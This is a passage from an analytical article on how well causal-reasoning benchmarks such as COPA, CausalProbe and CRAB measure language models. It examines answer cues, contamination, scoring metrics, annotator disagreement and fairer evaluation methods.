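Du and colleagues knew about this problem when they built e-CARE, so they used a program to replace wrong options that were too easy to spot. Afterwards, three language models that saw only the options scored between 54% and 56%. The options alone still help a little, but far too little to explain scores above 80%.

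Cues in the training questions matter even less for chatbots, which usually answer COPA without being fine-tuned on it first. They could have learned the cues only from copies of COPA in their general training data.

### Choosing between two options

The two-option format helps models in a less obvious way. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, tested four OpenAI models in March and April 2023. They first asked the usual question of which of two options is the cause or effect. They then paired the premise with each option separately and asked whether the two events were causally related.

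| Model | COPA, choosing | COPA, yes or no | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 94.4 | 74.0 | 55.6 | 92.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 93.2 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.3 | 69.7 | 96.3 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4 | 98.1 | 68.2 | 97.9 | 38.5 |

The last two columns split the yes-or-no accuracy (%) into pairs with the right option and pairs with the wrong one. On COPA, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.1% when it chose between two options to 68.2% when it judged each one separately, or from 0.96 to 0.36 after correction for guessing. It said yes to nearly every real cause but also to 61.5% of the wrong options, so it must have accepted both options in roughly six questions out of ten. On e-CARE its accuracy fell from 84.5% to 71.2%.

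A model can rank causes correctly and still fail a test that asks whether each one is a cause, yes or no. Suppose it rates a blow to the head at 90 out of 100 as a cause of a man's unconsciousness, and the theft of his wallet at 60. That ranking is enough to choose between them, but to answer yes or no about each, the model also needs a cutoff. It gets both answers right if the cutoff is 75, but wrongly counts the theft as a cause if the cutoff is 50.

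Gao and colleagues' other results fit this account. Without examples, text-davinci-003 correctly labelled 41.0% of the causal pairs in e-CARE and 86.4% of the non-causal ones. With three worked examples, it correctly labelled 90.3% and 41.3%. Overall accuracy rose by only two points, so the examples mostly moved the model's cutoff for calling a pair causal and taught it little about causes.

Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the later models' bias towards yes. People often write about what causes what, but seldom write that two events are unrelated. Training on human feedback, in which a model learns to give answers that people prefer, may also add to the bias. When they applied such training to an open model, FLAN-T5, its accuracy on non-causal pairs in one set of news stories fell from 18.6% to 1.5%.

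The labels are partly to blame, though. COPA's creators claimed only that the wrong option is less plausible, but Gao and colleagues counted it as non-causal. For example, a neighbour who hears a knock might well leave the house to see who is there. A model that accepts this as a possible effect is not obviously mistaken, so this labelling accounts for part of what Gao and colleagues call "causal hallucination".

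In Causal-TimeBank, a collection of news articles in which annotators marked the causal pairs, GPT-4 found 97.4% of them, but only 6.1% of the pairs it called causal were actually causal. Non-causal pairs vastly outnumber causal ones there, so even a moderate bias towards calling pairs causal produces mostly false alarms. Each COPA question has two options, exactly one of which is right, so this bias does not lower the score.

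Models can also argue for either option. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models to explain each option in COPA and e-CARE as if it were the answer. A logic program then checked whether each explanation led from the premise to the conclusion. Picking the option whose explanation passed was right only 51% to 55% of the time, because the explanations of wrong options were usually just as consistent. How much the models hedged was a better guide to which option was more plausible. On COPA, picking the explanation that GPT-3.5 worded with more certainty was right 70% of the time.

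How newer models behave on the yes-or-no version is unclear, since these results come from models that OpenAI has long since replaced.

### Familiar questions and fresh ones

COPA's questions and answers have been on the public web for over a decade. Gordon offers both the practice and the test questions for download on his website and relies on competitors' honesty. Companies that train models on much of the web have probably included COPA in their training data many times. Even without COPA, that data would contain many similar questions.

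Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two levels of causal reasoning in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Level 1 is retrieving causal knowledge, either from what the model learned in training or from the text it is given. Level 2 is working out causal knowledge that may be new to the model. They argue that language models manage only level 1. This is similar to the "causal parrots" view that models repeat causal statements they have read.

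The CausalProbe-2024 benchmark tests this with questions based on BBC and Guardian articles published between January and April 2024. The four models tested had training data that ended in August 2023 or earlier. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned the articles into questions, each with a short background passage. It wrote ordinary causal questions for the easy version, and for the hard version it also invented false cause-effect pairs as wrong options.

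These are the accuracies, in per cent, with direct prompts. The third row is a set of questions written by ChatGPT.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2 | 93.7 | 94.8 | 99.1 |
| e-CARE | 68.4 | 77.8 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| ChatGPT-written questions | 67.3 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
| CausalProbe, easy | 61.6 | 71.5 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| CausalProbe, hard | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

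Claude 3 Opus scored 23 points lower on the easy CausalProbe questions than on COPA, and 30 points lower on the hard ones. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the material being new, since the source articles cover everyday news in ordinary vocabulary.

Several things weaken that conclusion. Scores do not fall steadily as questions get newer, since three of the four models did better on the ChatGPT-written questions than on the older e-CARE. CausalProbe also differs from COPA in ways other than age. It has passages to read, a program wrote its questions, and its hard version contains deliberate traps. The drop from the easy to the hard version cannot be due to freshness, because both use the same articles.

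Some of the official answers are probably wrong as well. Three volunteers answered each of 260 hard questions, and at least two chose the official answer on 232 of them (89.2%). Claude 3 Opus scored 73.3% on those 232 questions, four points more than on the full set, so faulty questions don't explain most of its errors. Seventeen volunteers, all with at least a master's degree, averaged about 87% on a trial of 20 hard questions.

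Chi and colleagues also tried to confirm that the material was new to the models. Their method averages the surprise (the negative log-probability) of the least likely words in a text, on the assumption that unseen text contains more surprising words. For Llama 3, the least likely tenth of the words averaged 16.64 on COPA and 9.03 on the easy CausalProbe questions. Chi and colleagues took the lower figure as a sign that the questions were new, but under the method's assumption, a lower figure implies the opposite. The CausalProbe figure may be lower because GPT-3.5 writes predictable prose. The publication dates are much better evidence that the models had not read the articles.

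Results were more encouraging on a third version of CausalProbe, which has one to four right answers per question. All four models struggled to find every right answer, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85% when they could miss some right answers as long as they chose no wrong ones. By contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted most of COPA's wrong options when Gao and colleagues showed them one at a time. CausalProbe's passages may have helped, because removing them lowered scores on the other two versions.

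Repeating the experiment on today's models would not settle the question, because their training data may include the 2024 articles. A high score could mean better reasoning or better recall. A fair test would need new articles each time. o3-mini, a later model trained to reason, still made mistakes on e-CARE, so such models don't automatically master the older material.

### Stored knowledge is still knowledge

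Even if these explanations are right, the high scores may reflect real causal knowledge. People also pick the hammer over the sock from memory, and Chi and colleagues concede that human readers rely on what they already know to answer such questions. If a model has learned from text that heavy objects break toes, it has learned a true general causal claim and can apply it to a man it has never read about.

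Shortcuts also explain less of the scores as models improve. Balanced training removed BERT's advantage on the easy questions but left RoBERTa's overall score intact. In Gao and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted 85% of GPT-4's explanations of why causes had their effects in e-CARE, close to the 89.5% for explanations by people. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because models also readily explain wrong options, but giving such explanations goes beyond matching words.

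Chi and colleagues offer a more basic reason for doubt. They argue that language models have trouble telling the order of words from the order of causes, because they learn to predict each word from the words before it and sentences often mention an effect before its cause. Luo and colleagues' much simpler program used phrases such as "caused by" to decide which word was the cause. It then identified the right direction for 80.1% of 894 word pairs, such as wine and headache, without seeing the sentences they came from. This suggests that language models can also learn the direction of causes, since they can learn from the same phrases.

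The program often failed on causal links that stored knowledge doesn't cover. Luo and colleagues had three judges decide whether the causal links in samples of the word pairs were common sense. The judges found that 19 of 20 links were common sense when the program got the direction right, but only 8 of 20 were when it got the direction wrong. The other 12 included a city that caused anger and a malfunction that caused inflammation, links that nobody could guess without reading the sentences.

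## How does the CRAB benchmark measure causal strength?

CRAB (the Causal Reasoning Assessment Benchmark) asks about particular events in the news, whereas general knowledge is enough to answer most COPA questions. Romanou, Montariol and colleagues (2023) built it from pairs of events in news articles and paid people to grade how much one event caused the other. They then compared these grades with the answers of three language models.

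In one example question from Yu and colleagues, the model is given two articles about fires in the Amazon. The first mentions that the EU has signed a trade deal with South America, and the second reports that Leonardo DiCaprio has pledged $5 million to fight the fires. The model must grade how much the trade deal caused the pledge, and the correct answer is that it didn't.

### From news stories to pairs of events

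Romanou and colleagues chose 20 news stories from the previous ten years, such as the Notre-Dame fire, the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. For each story, they took the top 20 articles from Google News, dropped those that were very short or behind a paywall, and cut the rest to about 250 words. That left 173 articles.

GPT-3 then listed the main events in each article. On a test set of 88 articles, 75% of the events it listed were correct, but it found only 65% of those it should have listed. Romanou and colleagues deleted reported opinions and fragments, and two experts checked the rest, leaving 384 events. The checks could remove false events but not restore missing ones, so CRAB probably omits some real causes.

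The researchers put each story's events in chronological order by hand and merged different descriptions of the same event. They then paired earlier events with later ones, which rules out one causal direction. Of the 2,730 pairs, 360 are in-document, meaning both events come from the same article. The other 2,370 are cross-document, so most CRAB questions require a model to connect two articles.

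### How people scored the pairs

The graders were 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who had passed a qualifying test that 400 people took. For each pair, at least seven of them read the article or articles and gave a score from 0 (no causal relationship) to 100 (a strong one). Romanou and colleagues averaged each pair's scores and sorted the averages into four classes.

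| | None (below 20) | Low (20–50) | Medium (50–80) | High (above 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-document pairs | 3.9% | 25.0% | 26.6% | 44.4% |
| Cross-document pairs | 13.1% | 37.6% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| All pairs | 11.9% | 35.9% | 25.5% | 26.7% |

Because the workers often disagreed, three language-technology researchers reviewed the 26.7% of pairs that had widely varying scores and an average near the border between two classes, and chose the better-fitting class for each pair. Unlike COPA, CRAB kept its borderline cases.

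A CRAB score is the average impression of a group of workers who have read one or two short articles. It is not a measure of causal power or a difference in probability, because a one-off event such as Musk's purchase has no rates to compare. Romanou and colleagues cite Halpern's work on degrees of responsibility, but the workers did not calculate those either.

### Causal frames and causal chains

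A causal frame consists of an event and all its candidate causes, each with its score. In the Twitter story, the frame for the company's permanent loss of many users contains three earlier events, including Musk's $44 billion purchase.

Romanou and colleagues point out that learning about one cause can make another seem weaker. However, the workers scored pairs of events rather than whole frames, and they read only the articles those events came from, so they may not have known about a rival cause in a different article.

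A causal chain shows how causes relate to one another. In the same story, an earlier event led to Musk's purchase of Twitter, and the purchase, a mediator, led to the company's removal from the New York Stock Exchange. Romanou and colleagues also use "chain" for groups of events with a confounder or a collider, which are not chains in the usual sense.

CRAB has 352 frames and 1,813 chains, according to the detailed counts. The paper's introduction swaps the two numbers.

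### The four tasks

Every question comes with the articles, and the model does one of four things:

- gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much one event caused another, which the researchers convert into one of the four classes;
- picks one of the four classes directly;
- answers yes or no to whether one event caused the other, where yes is correct if people scored the pair above 50;
- picks the most likely cause of an event from four candidates in its frame, where the correct answer is the one with the highest score.

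In the scoring task, the models did not produce usable numbers until Romanou and colleagues added an explanation of the score ranges to the prompt.

### What macro-F1 measures

Romanou and colleagues report macro-F1 instead of accuracy. It combines precision and recall, which they calculated for each class. For the class "high", precision is the share of the model's "high" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of truly high pairs that the model labels "high". The F1 score balances the two:

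F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are GPT-4's results when it picked a class directly. The last column is an estimate worked out from the others.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 | Pairs in the class | Times GPT-4 chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 722 | about 770 |
| Medium | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 685 | about 740 |
| Low | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 968 | about 790 |
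| None | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 324 | about 410 |

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the four F1 scores, here about 0.455. Romanou and colleagues multiply it by 100 and report 45.6, which differs slightly because of rounding. GPT-4's accuracy on the same questions was about 47%.

Macro-F1 weights every class equally, so a model gains little by repeating the most common answer. A model that always answered "low" would be right on 35.9% of pairs but have a macro-F1 of only 13. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that random guessing scores at most 25 with four classes and 50 with two.

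Macro-F1 can also refer to a second formula, which averages precision and recall across classes before combining them. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) proves that the two results can differ by as much as 50 points on this scale. For GPT-4, the second formula gives about 46, so the choice makes little difference here.

### The results in 2023

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3 and Flan-Alpaca, a small open model. These macro-F1 scores are now mainly of historical interest.

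| Task | Flan-Alpaca | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Best score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 21.6 | 25.8 | 54.7 | 25 |
| Four classes | 11.0 | 35.0 | 45.6 | 25 |
| Yes or no | 60.1 | 57.2 | 73.9 | 50 |
| Choice among four causes | 39.9 | 59.7 | 53.8 | 25 |

GPT-4's score fell from 73.9 on yes-or-no questions to 45.6 with four classes. Guessing also scores lower with four classes, but that explains only part of the drop. GPT-4 got 48% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on the yes-or-no questions, and 27% with four classes.

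In the CRAB task most like COPA, models choose among four causes. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on COPA but scored only 53.8 on this task, so choosing a cause can also be hard when the options are related events from one news story and several of them may have contributed. GPT-3 did better than GPT-4, but it had also written the event descriptions, which may have helped.

### Did GPT-4 overrate causes?

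Romanou and colleagues report that models tended to rate causal links as stronger than people did. GPT-4 often rated medium links as high and unrelated events as medium. The models also tended to answer yes for pairs that people had scored above 50, and their results got worse when the researchers raised that cutoff to count only strong links. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models can identify related events but do not single out the main cause.

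The class results support this only in part. GPT-4 chose "high" and "medium" somewhat more often than the workers' scores warranted, but it also chose "none" about 27% too often and "low" too rarely. If "none", "low", "medium" and "high" count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, GPT-4's average grade was about 1.69, compared with 1.67 for people. It overrated many links but underrated enough others that the errors nearly cancelled out.

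Koupaee, Bai and colleagues (2025) later reused the yes-or-no version in *Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts*, testing GPT-4o on the in-document pairs. The model scored 68.0 when it listed all the causal links in an article at once, 74.5 when it judged each pair separately, and 77.5 when several copies of it, each looking for a different kind of connection, discussed their answers.

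Those numbers can't be compared directly with GPT-4's, because Koupaee and colleagues added a reversed copy of every causal pair and labelled it non-causal. Roughly 70% of the non-causal pairs in their test were reversals, going by CRAB's class shares. A model could get many of them right just by knowing which event came first.

### Same article or different articles

Romanou and colleagues also split the results by whether the events came from the same article and by whether they happened before January 2022, which they took as the end of the models' training data. These are GPT-4's scores:

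| Task | Same article | Different articles | Before 2022 | From 2022 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 56.4 | 53.5 |
| Four classes | 46.1 | 45.0 | 43.1 | 46.7 |
| Yes or no | 80.0 | 72.6 | 76.5 | 72.0 |
| Choice among four causes | 67.3 | 43.1 | 63.3 | 44.5 |

On the choice task, GPT-4 scored 24 points higher when the effect and the correct cause came from the same article. Romanou and colleagues suggest that journalists usually spell out causal links within an article, while readers must infer links between articles.

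This gap could also come from a simpler habit of preferring candidates from the same article as the effect. That preference raises the score when the right answer is in that article and lowers it when the answer is elsewhere. In 33% of cases, GPT-4 wrongly chose a candidate from the same article. The preference has some basis, since people rated 44.4% of in-document links as high but only 24.0% of cross-document links.

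Some models did worse on in-document pairs than on cross-document pairs in some tasks. With four classes, GPT-4 scored only about one point higher on in-document pairs, and GPT-3 scored 27.4 on in-document pairs and 34.9 on cross-document pairs. Flan-Alpaca also did worse on in-document pairs when it gave scores from 0 to 100.

### Older and newer events

The models might have remembered the causes of older events from their training data. On the choice task, GPT-4 scored 19 points lower for events from 2022 on than for earlier ones, while GPT-3 dropped by 10 points and Flan-Alpaca by 9. Romanou and colleagues conclude that stored knowledge may have helped, even though every question came with the articles.

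The evidence from the other tasks is weaker. GPT-4's scores fell by 3 points on the 0-to-100 task and by 4.5 points on yes-or-no questions, but rose by 3.6 points with four classes. The newer stories also differ in subject, so a difference in difficulty could look like an effect of memory. Many are about business, such as UBS's takeover of Credit Suisse, while the older ones include the Notre-Dame fire and the MeToo movement.

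### Do models handle simple chains better?

Romanou and colleagues conclude that models do worse on complex causal structures than on simple linear chains. They compared macro-F1 scores for three structures, using the four classes:

| Structure | Number in CRAB | Flan-Alpaca | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation (A causes B, and B causes C) | 774 | 49.4 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| Confounding (A causes both B and C) | 924 | 38.1 | 38.1 | 44.9 |
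| Collider (A and B both cause C) | 115 | 29.3 | 28.0 | 25.1 |

Mediation is the simple linear chain. GPT-4, the best model overall, did worse on it than on confounding, which contradicts the conclusion that models do better on simple chains than on more complex causal structures. GPT-3 did only 2 points better on mediation than on confounding, so the conclusion clearly holds only for Flan-Alpaca. All three models did worst on colliders, although CRAB has far fewer of them.

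Flan-Alpaca scored only 11.0 overall on the four-class task, about what a model would get by giving nearly every pair the same answer, but it beat GPT-4 by 11 points on mediation. This is probably because each causal structure contains a different mix of strong and weak links. A model that favours one class can score well on a structure with many links of that class without understanding the structure.

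The results for causal frames have the same problem. Romanou and colleagues report that models do better when strong causes stand out clearly from weak ones than when a frame contains links of every strength. GPT-4 scored 45.2 on the frames with the clearest separation and 36.8 on the mixed ones. But GPT-3 scored about the same on both (29.1 and 29.0), and Flan-Alpaca did worse on the clearest frames (5.0) than on the mixed ones (13.0).

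GPT-4's advantage may not come from the structure either. It recognised high and low links better than medium ones, so it should do better on frames with few medium links, whatever their structure. The mixed frames are also larger, with about nine candidate causes on average, compared with three or four in the others.

### Training models on CRAB

Romanou and colleagues also fine-tuned two models to see whether they could learn the task from examples. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a model that classifies text, and Llama 2 7B, a small chatbot-style model, on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. In separate splits, the test set was the five newest stories, five randomly chosen stories, or a random quarter of all pairs.

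| Task | Model | Newest stories | Random stories | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 0 to 100 | DeBERTa | 21.6 | 21.4 | 22.9 |
| Score from 0 to 100 | Llama 2 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 32.8 |
| Four classes | DeBERTa | 29.4 | 35.8 | 60.8 |
| Four classes | Llama 2 | 23.2 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| Yes or no | DeBERTa | 62.5 | 74.2 | 76.6 |
| Yes or no | Llama 2 | 51.1 | 51.9 | 58.5 |

On the four-class task, DeBERTa scored 60.8 when the pairs were split at random between training and testing, but only 35.8 on stories it had not trained on. A random split puts the same stories and events in both sets. Each event belongs to about 14 pairs on average, so a model can learn that a certain event is usually a strong cause and reuse that in the test. This does not help on new stories, where DeBERTa scored well below the 45.6 that GPT-4 reached without any training on CRAB.

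DeBERTa did much better on yes-or-no questions, scoring 74.2 on new stories, about the same as GPT-4 on the full set. Training on other stories was therefore enough for it to judge fairly well whether two events were causally linked, but helped much less with judging how strong the link was. Even the result for new stories may be slightly too high, because the list of 20 stories includes the Twitter takeover twice, and a split by story could put one copy in the training data and the other in the test.

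## How much of the gap comes from the way CRAB is scored?

Scoring probably explains a large part of the gap for the models that do best on CRAB, and much less of it for those that score near chance. CRAB's official answers average the opinions of people who often disagreed. The models were also given different definitions of the answers than those people were, and a near miss counts as completely wrong. COPA largely avoids these problems because it includes only questions on which people agreed.

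### How well the workers agreed

Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of agreement among raters. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1, and they agree on six. But 14 of their 20 labels are 0, so they would agree about 56% of the time by chance, and alpha is only 0.095.

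Romanou and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha for CRAB's workers after sorting their scores into the four classes. They weighted each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing "none" with "high" counts nine times as much as confusing neighbouring classes. Alpha was 0.28 overall, 0.38 for pairs of events in the "none" and "high" classes, and between 0.04 and 0.12 for pairs in neighbouring classes. Krippendorff's usual standard is 0.8, and the lowest acceptable value for tentative conclusions is 0.667, according to Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*.

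Agreement between raters is low for neighbouring classes partly because the pairs in them are similar, which leaves raters few clear differences to agree on. Still, a single worker could hardly tell a low link from a medium one.

Romanou and colleagues give two reasons for the low agreement. The better one is that different workers scored different pairs, and some people are stricter than others. The other, that each pair had many raters, is doubtful because Krippendorff's formula adjusts for the number of raters. Carelessness may also have contributed, since the job paid 80 cents for three pairs from one article and 90 cents for five pairs from two articles. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found near-random agreement among crowd workers on a different task and attributed some of their errors to inattention.

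The three experts who reviewed the borderline pairs reached an alpha of 0.70, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than usual. They saw the workers' average score and chose only between the two nearest classes, so they could not disagree by more than one class. Choosing at random would have given an alpha of about 0.73 if the three borders between classes were equally common and the experts' alpha also used squared differences.

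### What averaging repairs

An average of seven scores is more reliable than one score. The article on the software package *krippendorffsalpha* explains that alpha with squared differences fits a simple statistical model, in which each score is the pair's true level plus random error. Under that model, the reliability of an average of seven is:

(7 × 0.28) / (1 + 6 × 0.28) = 0.73

If a second panel of seven workers scored every pair, its averages would therefore correlate with the first panel's at about 0.73. Assuming that the averages follow a bell curve, a rough calculation shows how often different judges would match CRAB's official answers:

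| Judge | Same class of four | Same side of 50 (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|
| A second panel of seven workers | about 52% | about 76% |
| Someone who knew what a huge panel would say on average | about 62% | about 83% |

GPT-4 matched about 47% of the four-class answers in 2023 and had a macro-F1 of 73.9 on the yes-or-no questions. Claude 3.5 later matched 57% to 58% of the four-class answers. By this estimate, GPT-4 scored not far below a second panel, and Claude 3.5 scored close to the highest anyone could expect.

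The estimate is uncertain because the experts' review changed some labels and the real scores may not follow a bell curve. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) warns that such ceilings depend on how researchers calculate them and on how many ratings each item has.

Averaging can also produce a label that nobody chose. If four workers score a pair at 90 and three score it at 10, the average is 56, so the official answer is "medium". This seems to have happened often. By majority vote, 1,444 of CRAB's pairs were in the "none" or "high" class, but only about 1,050 are in the final data.

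### Can people really score 98.7%?

Yu and colleagues tested three graduate students, who averaged 98.7% on CRAB, or about four mistakes in 300 answers. This high score is hard to reconcile with the workers' disagreement.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that when the official answer is a majority opinion, a new expert's expected accuracy equals the share of raters who supported it. They checked this on chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled. Three other radiologists matched the majority 95% of the time when all five had agreed, but only 63% when the five had split three to two. By this rule, a score of 98.7% requires nearly unanimous raters.

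Both CRAB figures could still be correct, because they measure different things. Alpha compares individual workers with one another, while the students' score compares them with an average, which is steadier. The students also trained together and may have shared a standard, whereas differences between strict and lenient workers lowered alpha. But the students could share a standard without knowing where a group of strangers had drawn the line between "low" and "medium". They probably reached 98.7% either because they had practiced on CRAB questions with known answers or because the labels are much more consistent than alpha suggests. Yu and colleagues report only that the training gave the students a strong foundation in causal reasoning.

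The students also scored higher on CRAB (98.7%) than on COPA (95.8%). It would be surprising if people found CRAB's disputed questions easier than COPA's, which were chosen for agreement. Until someone repeats the test, the CRAB score is a poor guide to what a model could achieve.

### Workers and models read different definitions

Romanou and colleagues explained the four classes to the workers in one way and to the models in another:

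| Class | Definition for workers | Definition for models |
|---|---|---|
| High | The first event is definitely responsible for the second | The same |
| Medium | The first event is responsible, but through one or more events in between | The first event "might have been responsible" |
| Low | The text gives no clue about a connection, though a small responsibility is possible | The text gives "a little indication" of a connection, but background information may suggest a weak one |
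| None | The events are related but definitely not causally | The same |

Suppose heavy rain bursts a dam, and the flood closes a school. The rain was definitely responsible for the closure, but only through the dam. Under their different instructions, a worker should choose "medium" and a model should choose "high". If the articles contain no clue about a connection, the worker should choose "low", while the model has good reason to choose "none".

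GPT-4 made both kinds of error, and some of its answers may have been correct readings of the prompt. CausalEval used the models' definitions too, so its scores have the same problem. Neither team reports testing models with the workers' definitions, a test that would show how much the mismatch affects the scores.

The workers' scale also mixes directness ("medium"), certainty ("definitely") and degree ("small responsibility"). A score of 40 could mean that an event was a minor cause or that the worker had no idea.

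People use such scales to express both uncertainty and degree. *Confidence and gradation in causal judgment* (2022) reanalysed four studies and found that most judgments on a continuous scale were effectively all or nothing, with some in between. In a new experiment, people gave more intermediate ratings when they were unsure. In a second experiment, confidence did not fully explain the ratings, which also depended on how normal the cause was and how many other candidates there were. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people often gave intermediate ratings with high confidence. A middling CRAB score could therefore reflect doubt, a real judgment of degree, or an average of opposite opinions.

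### Always answering "low"

Always answering "low" is right about 36% of the time on CRAB, which is better than GPT-4o's direct answers (33%) and o3-mini (32.2%). Claude 3.5's best score, 58%, is about a third of the way from this baseline to a perfect score.

Yu and colleagues replaced macro-F1 with accuracy because accuracy is simple and widely used. This makes scores easier to compare across benchmarks, but it also lets a model score higher by favouring the most common answer, which macro-F1 guards against.

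A model can score below the baseline and still know something about causal strength. Suppose a model judged every pair correctly but always answered one class too high. It would be right only on the pairs that are already "high", about 27% of the total, yet it would put almost all the pairs in the right order.

### The same judge on two kinds of test

Choosing between two causes is much easier than placing one cause in a class, even for a judge whose sense of causal strength stays the same. Suppose the judge scores causes from 0 to 100 with a random error that has a standard deviation of 15 points.

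If the true scores of two causes are 80 and 20, the judge picks the wrong one only if it misjudges the difference by more than 60 points. The errors in the two scores combine to about 21 points (15 × √2), so the judge is right 99.8% of the time.

Now the judge must place a single cause in a class that runs from 50 to 80. The judge is right 68% of the time when the cause's true score is 65, the middle of the class, and 48% of the time when it is at either edge. If true scores are spread evenly across the class, the judge is right about 61% of the time on average.

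| Random error | Right choice, causes 60 points apart | Right choice, causes 20 points apart | Right 30-point class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 99.8% | 83% | 61% |
| 25 points | 95% | 71% | 43% |
| 35 points | 89% | 66% | 32% |

Claude 3.5 scored 98% on COPA and 57% on CRAB with direct prompts, close to what a judge with an error of 15 to 20 points would score. The gap between its scores can therefore be explained without assuming a separate weakness in judging causal strength.

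Judging error alone does not explain the CRAB scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini. An error large enough to produce a CRAB score of about 33% would also cause mistakes on COPA, where GPT-4o was right every time and o3-mini 99.8% of the time. Even if COPA's options were 100 points apart, a judge with an error of 35 points would choose correctly only about 98% of the time. Something else must have lowered their CRAB scores, such as the different definitions, a bias towards certain classes or real difficulty with the news stories.

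The table also helps explain why GPT-4 did poorly on CRAB's own choice task, where the four options are often close in strength.

### All-or-nothing scoring of groups

Romanou and colleagues also report exact match, which counts a causal frame as correct only if the model gives every candidate cause in it the right class. GPT-4 did this for 6.1% of frames. The score is low partly because one wrong pair makes the whole frame wrong. If a model is right on 45% of pairs and its errors are independent, it gets every pair right in about 9% of frames with three pairs (0.45³) and about 0.08% of frames with nine.

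| Type of frame | Average number of pairs | Expected exact match at 45% per pair | GPT-4's exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No causal links | 3.0 | 9% | 24.2% (8 of 33) |
| Strong causes stand out clearly | 3.5 | 6% | 16.7% (4 of 24) |
| Links of every strength | 9.3 | 0.06% | 1.3% (2 of 149) |

GPT-4 beat the expected figures, perhaps because frames vary in size and its errors tended to occur together in the same stories. Even so, we would expect larger frames alone to produce the steep fall from the first row to the last, so the fall is not good evidence that GPT-4 struggled with complicated causal structures.

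### Why a real weakness probably remains

The scoring problems affect every model, but some models do much better than others. On 500 questions each, Google's Gemma-2-27B scored 47.4% with a direct prompt and o3-mini scored 32.2%, a difference far too large to be chance. DeepSeek-V3 reached 56% with step-by-step prompts. Unreliable labels tend to shrink such differences, so the true ones may be larger. The better models may score higher only because they draw the lines between classes where the workers did, which is itself part of judging strength because it means using the scale as other people do.

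The models that Romanou and colleagues tested also tended to rate causal links too high, although GPT-4's overratings and underratings nearly cancelled out. The different definitions do not explain why models rated the link between some unrelated events as medium, because "none" was defined the same way for workers and models.

Other models err in the opposite direction. Zhao and colleagues describe "causal neglect" in Alibaba's Qwen models, which often do not identify one event as the cause of another even when the text contains enough evidence. They suggest that training the models to follow instructions made them more cautious. Disagreement among raters cannot explain why one family of models identifies too many causes and another too few.

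Simpler scoring raises the numbers, but they are still not high. On the yes-or-no version that Koupaee and colleagues used, GPT-4o scored 74.5 when judging one pair at a time, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 56.4, not far above guessing. The dividing line of 50 in that version falls between "low" and "medium", where the workers' agreement (alpha) was only 0.08, so many of the yes-or-no answers used for scoring are doubtful.

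### Fairer ways to score

Rank correlation measures whether a model orders pairs from weakest to strongest as people do. It would give a nearly perfect score to a model that always answers one class too high. It would also show whether a model can judge relative strength without knowing the workers' cutoffs between classes.

Another option is to give credit for near misses. If the workers' average is 82, the official class is "high", so a model that answers 78 is marked as wrong as one that answers 5. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), a competition on learning from human disagreement, instead measured the distance between predicted ratings and each person's rating, as a share of the scale. On a 0 to 100 scale, the first model would be off from the average by 4% and the second by 77%.

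Leonardelli and colleagues also compared the distribution of human ratings with the distribution a model predicted. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far, to match the other. For the pair that four workers scored at 90 and three at 10, the official answer is "medium". A model that puts all its probability on "medium" gets a distance of 1.43 classes, because four-sevenths of the probability must move one class and three-sevenths must move two. A model that puts everything on "high" gets a smaller distance, 1.29. A four-to-three split between "high" and "none" gets a distance of zero.

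Current models may not do well on such a test. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) notes that developers train models to predict the majority answer. It recommends checking both whether a model's answers match the distribution of human answers and whether the model is less certain where people disagree, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), earlier studies found that the spread of models' answers only partly matches human disagreement.

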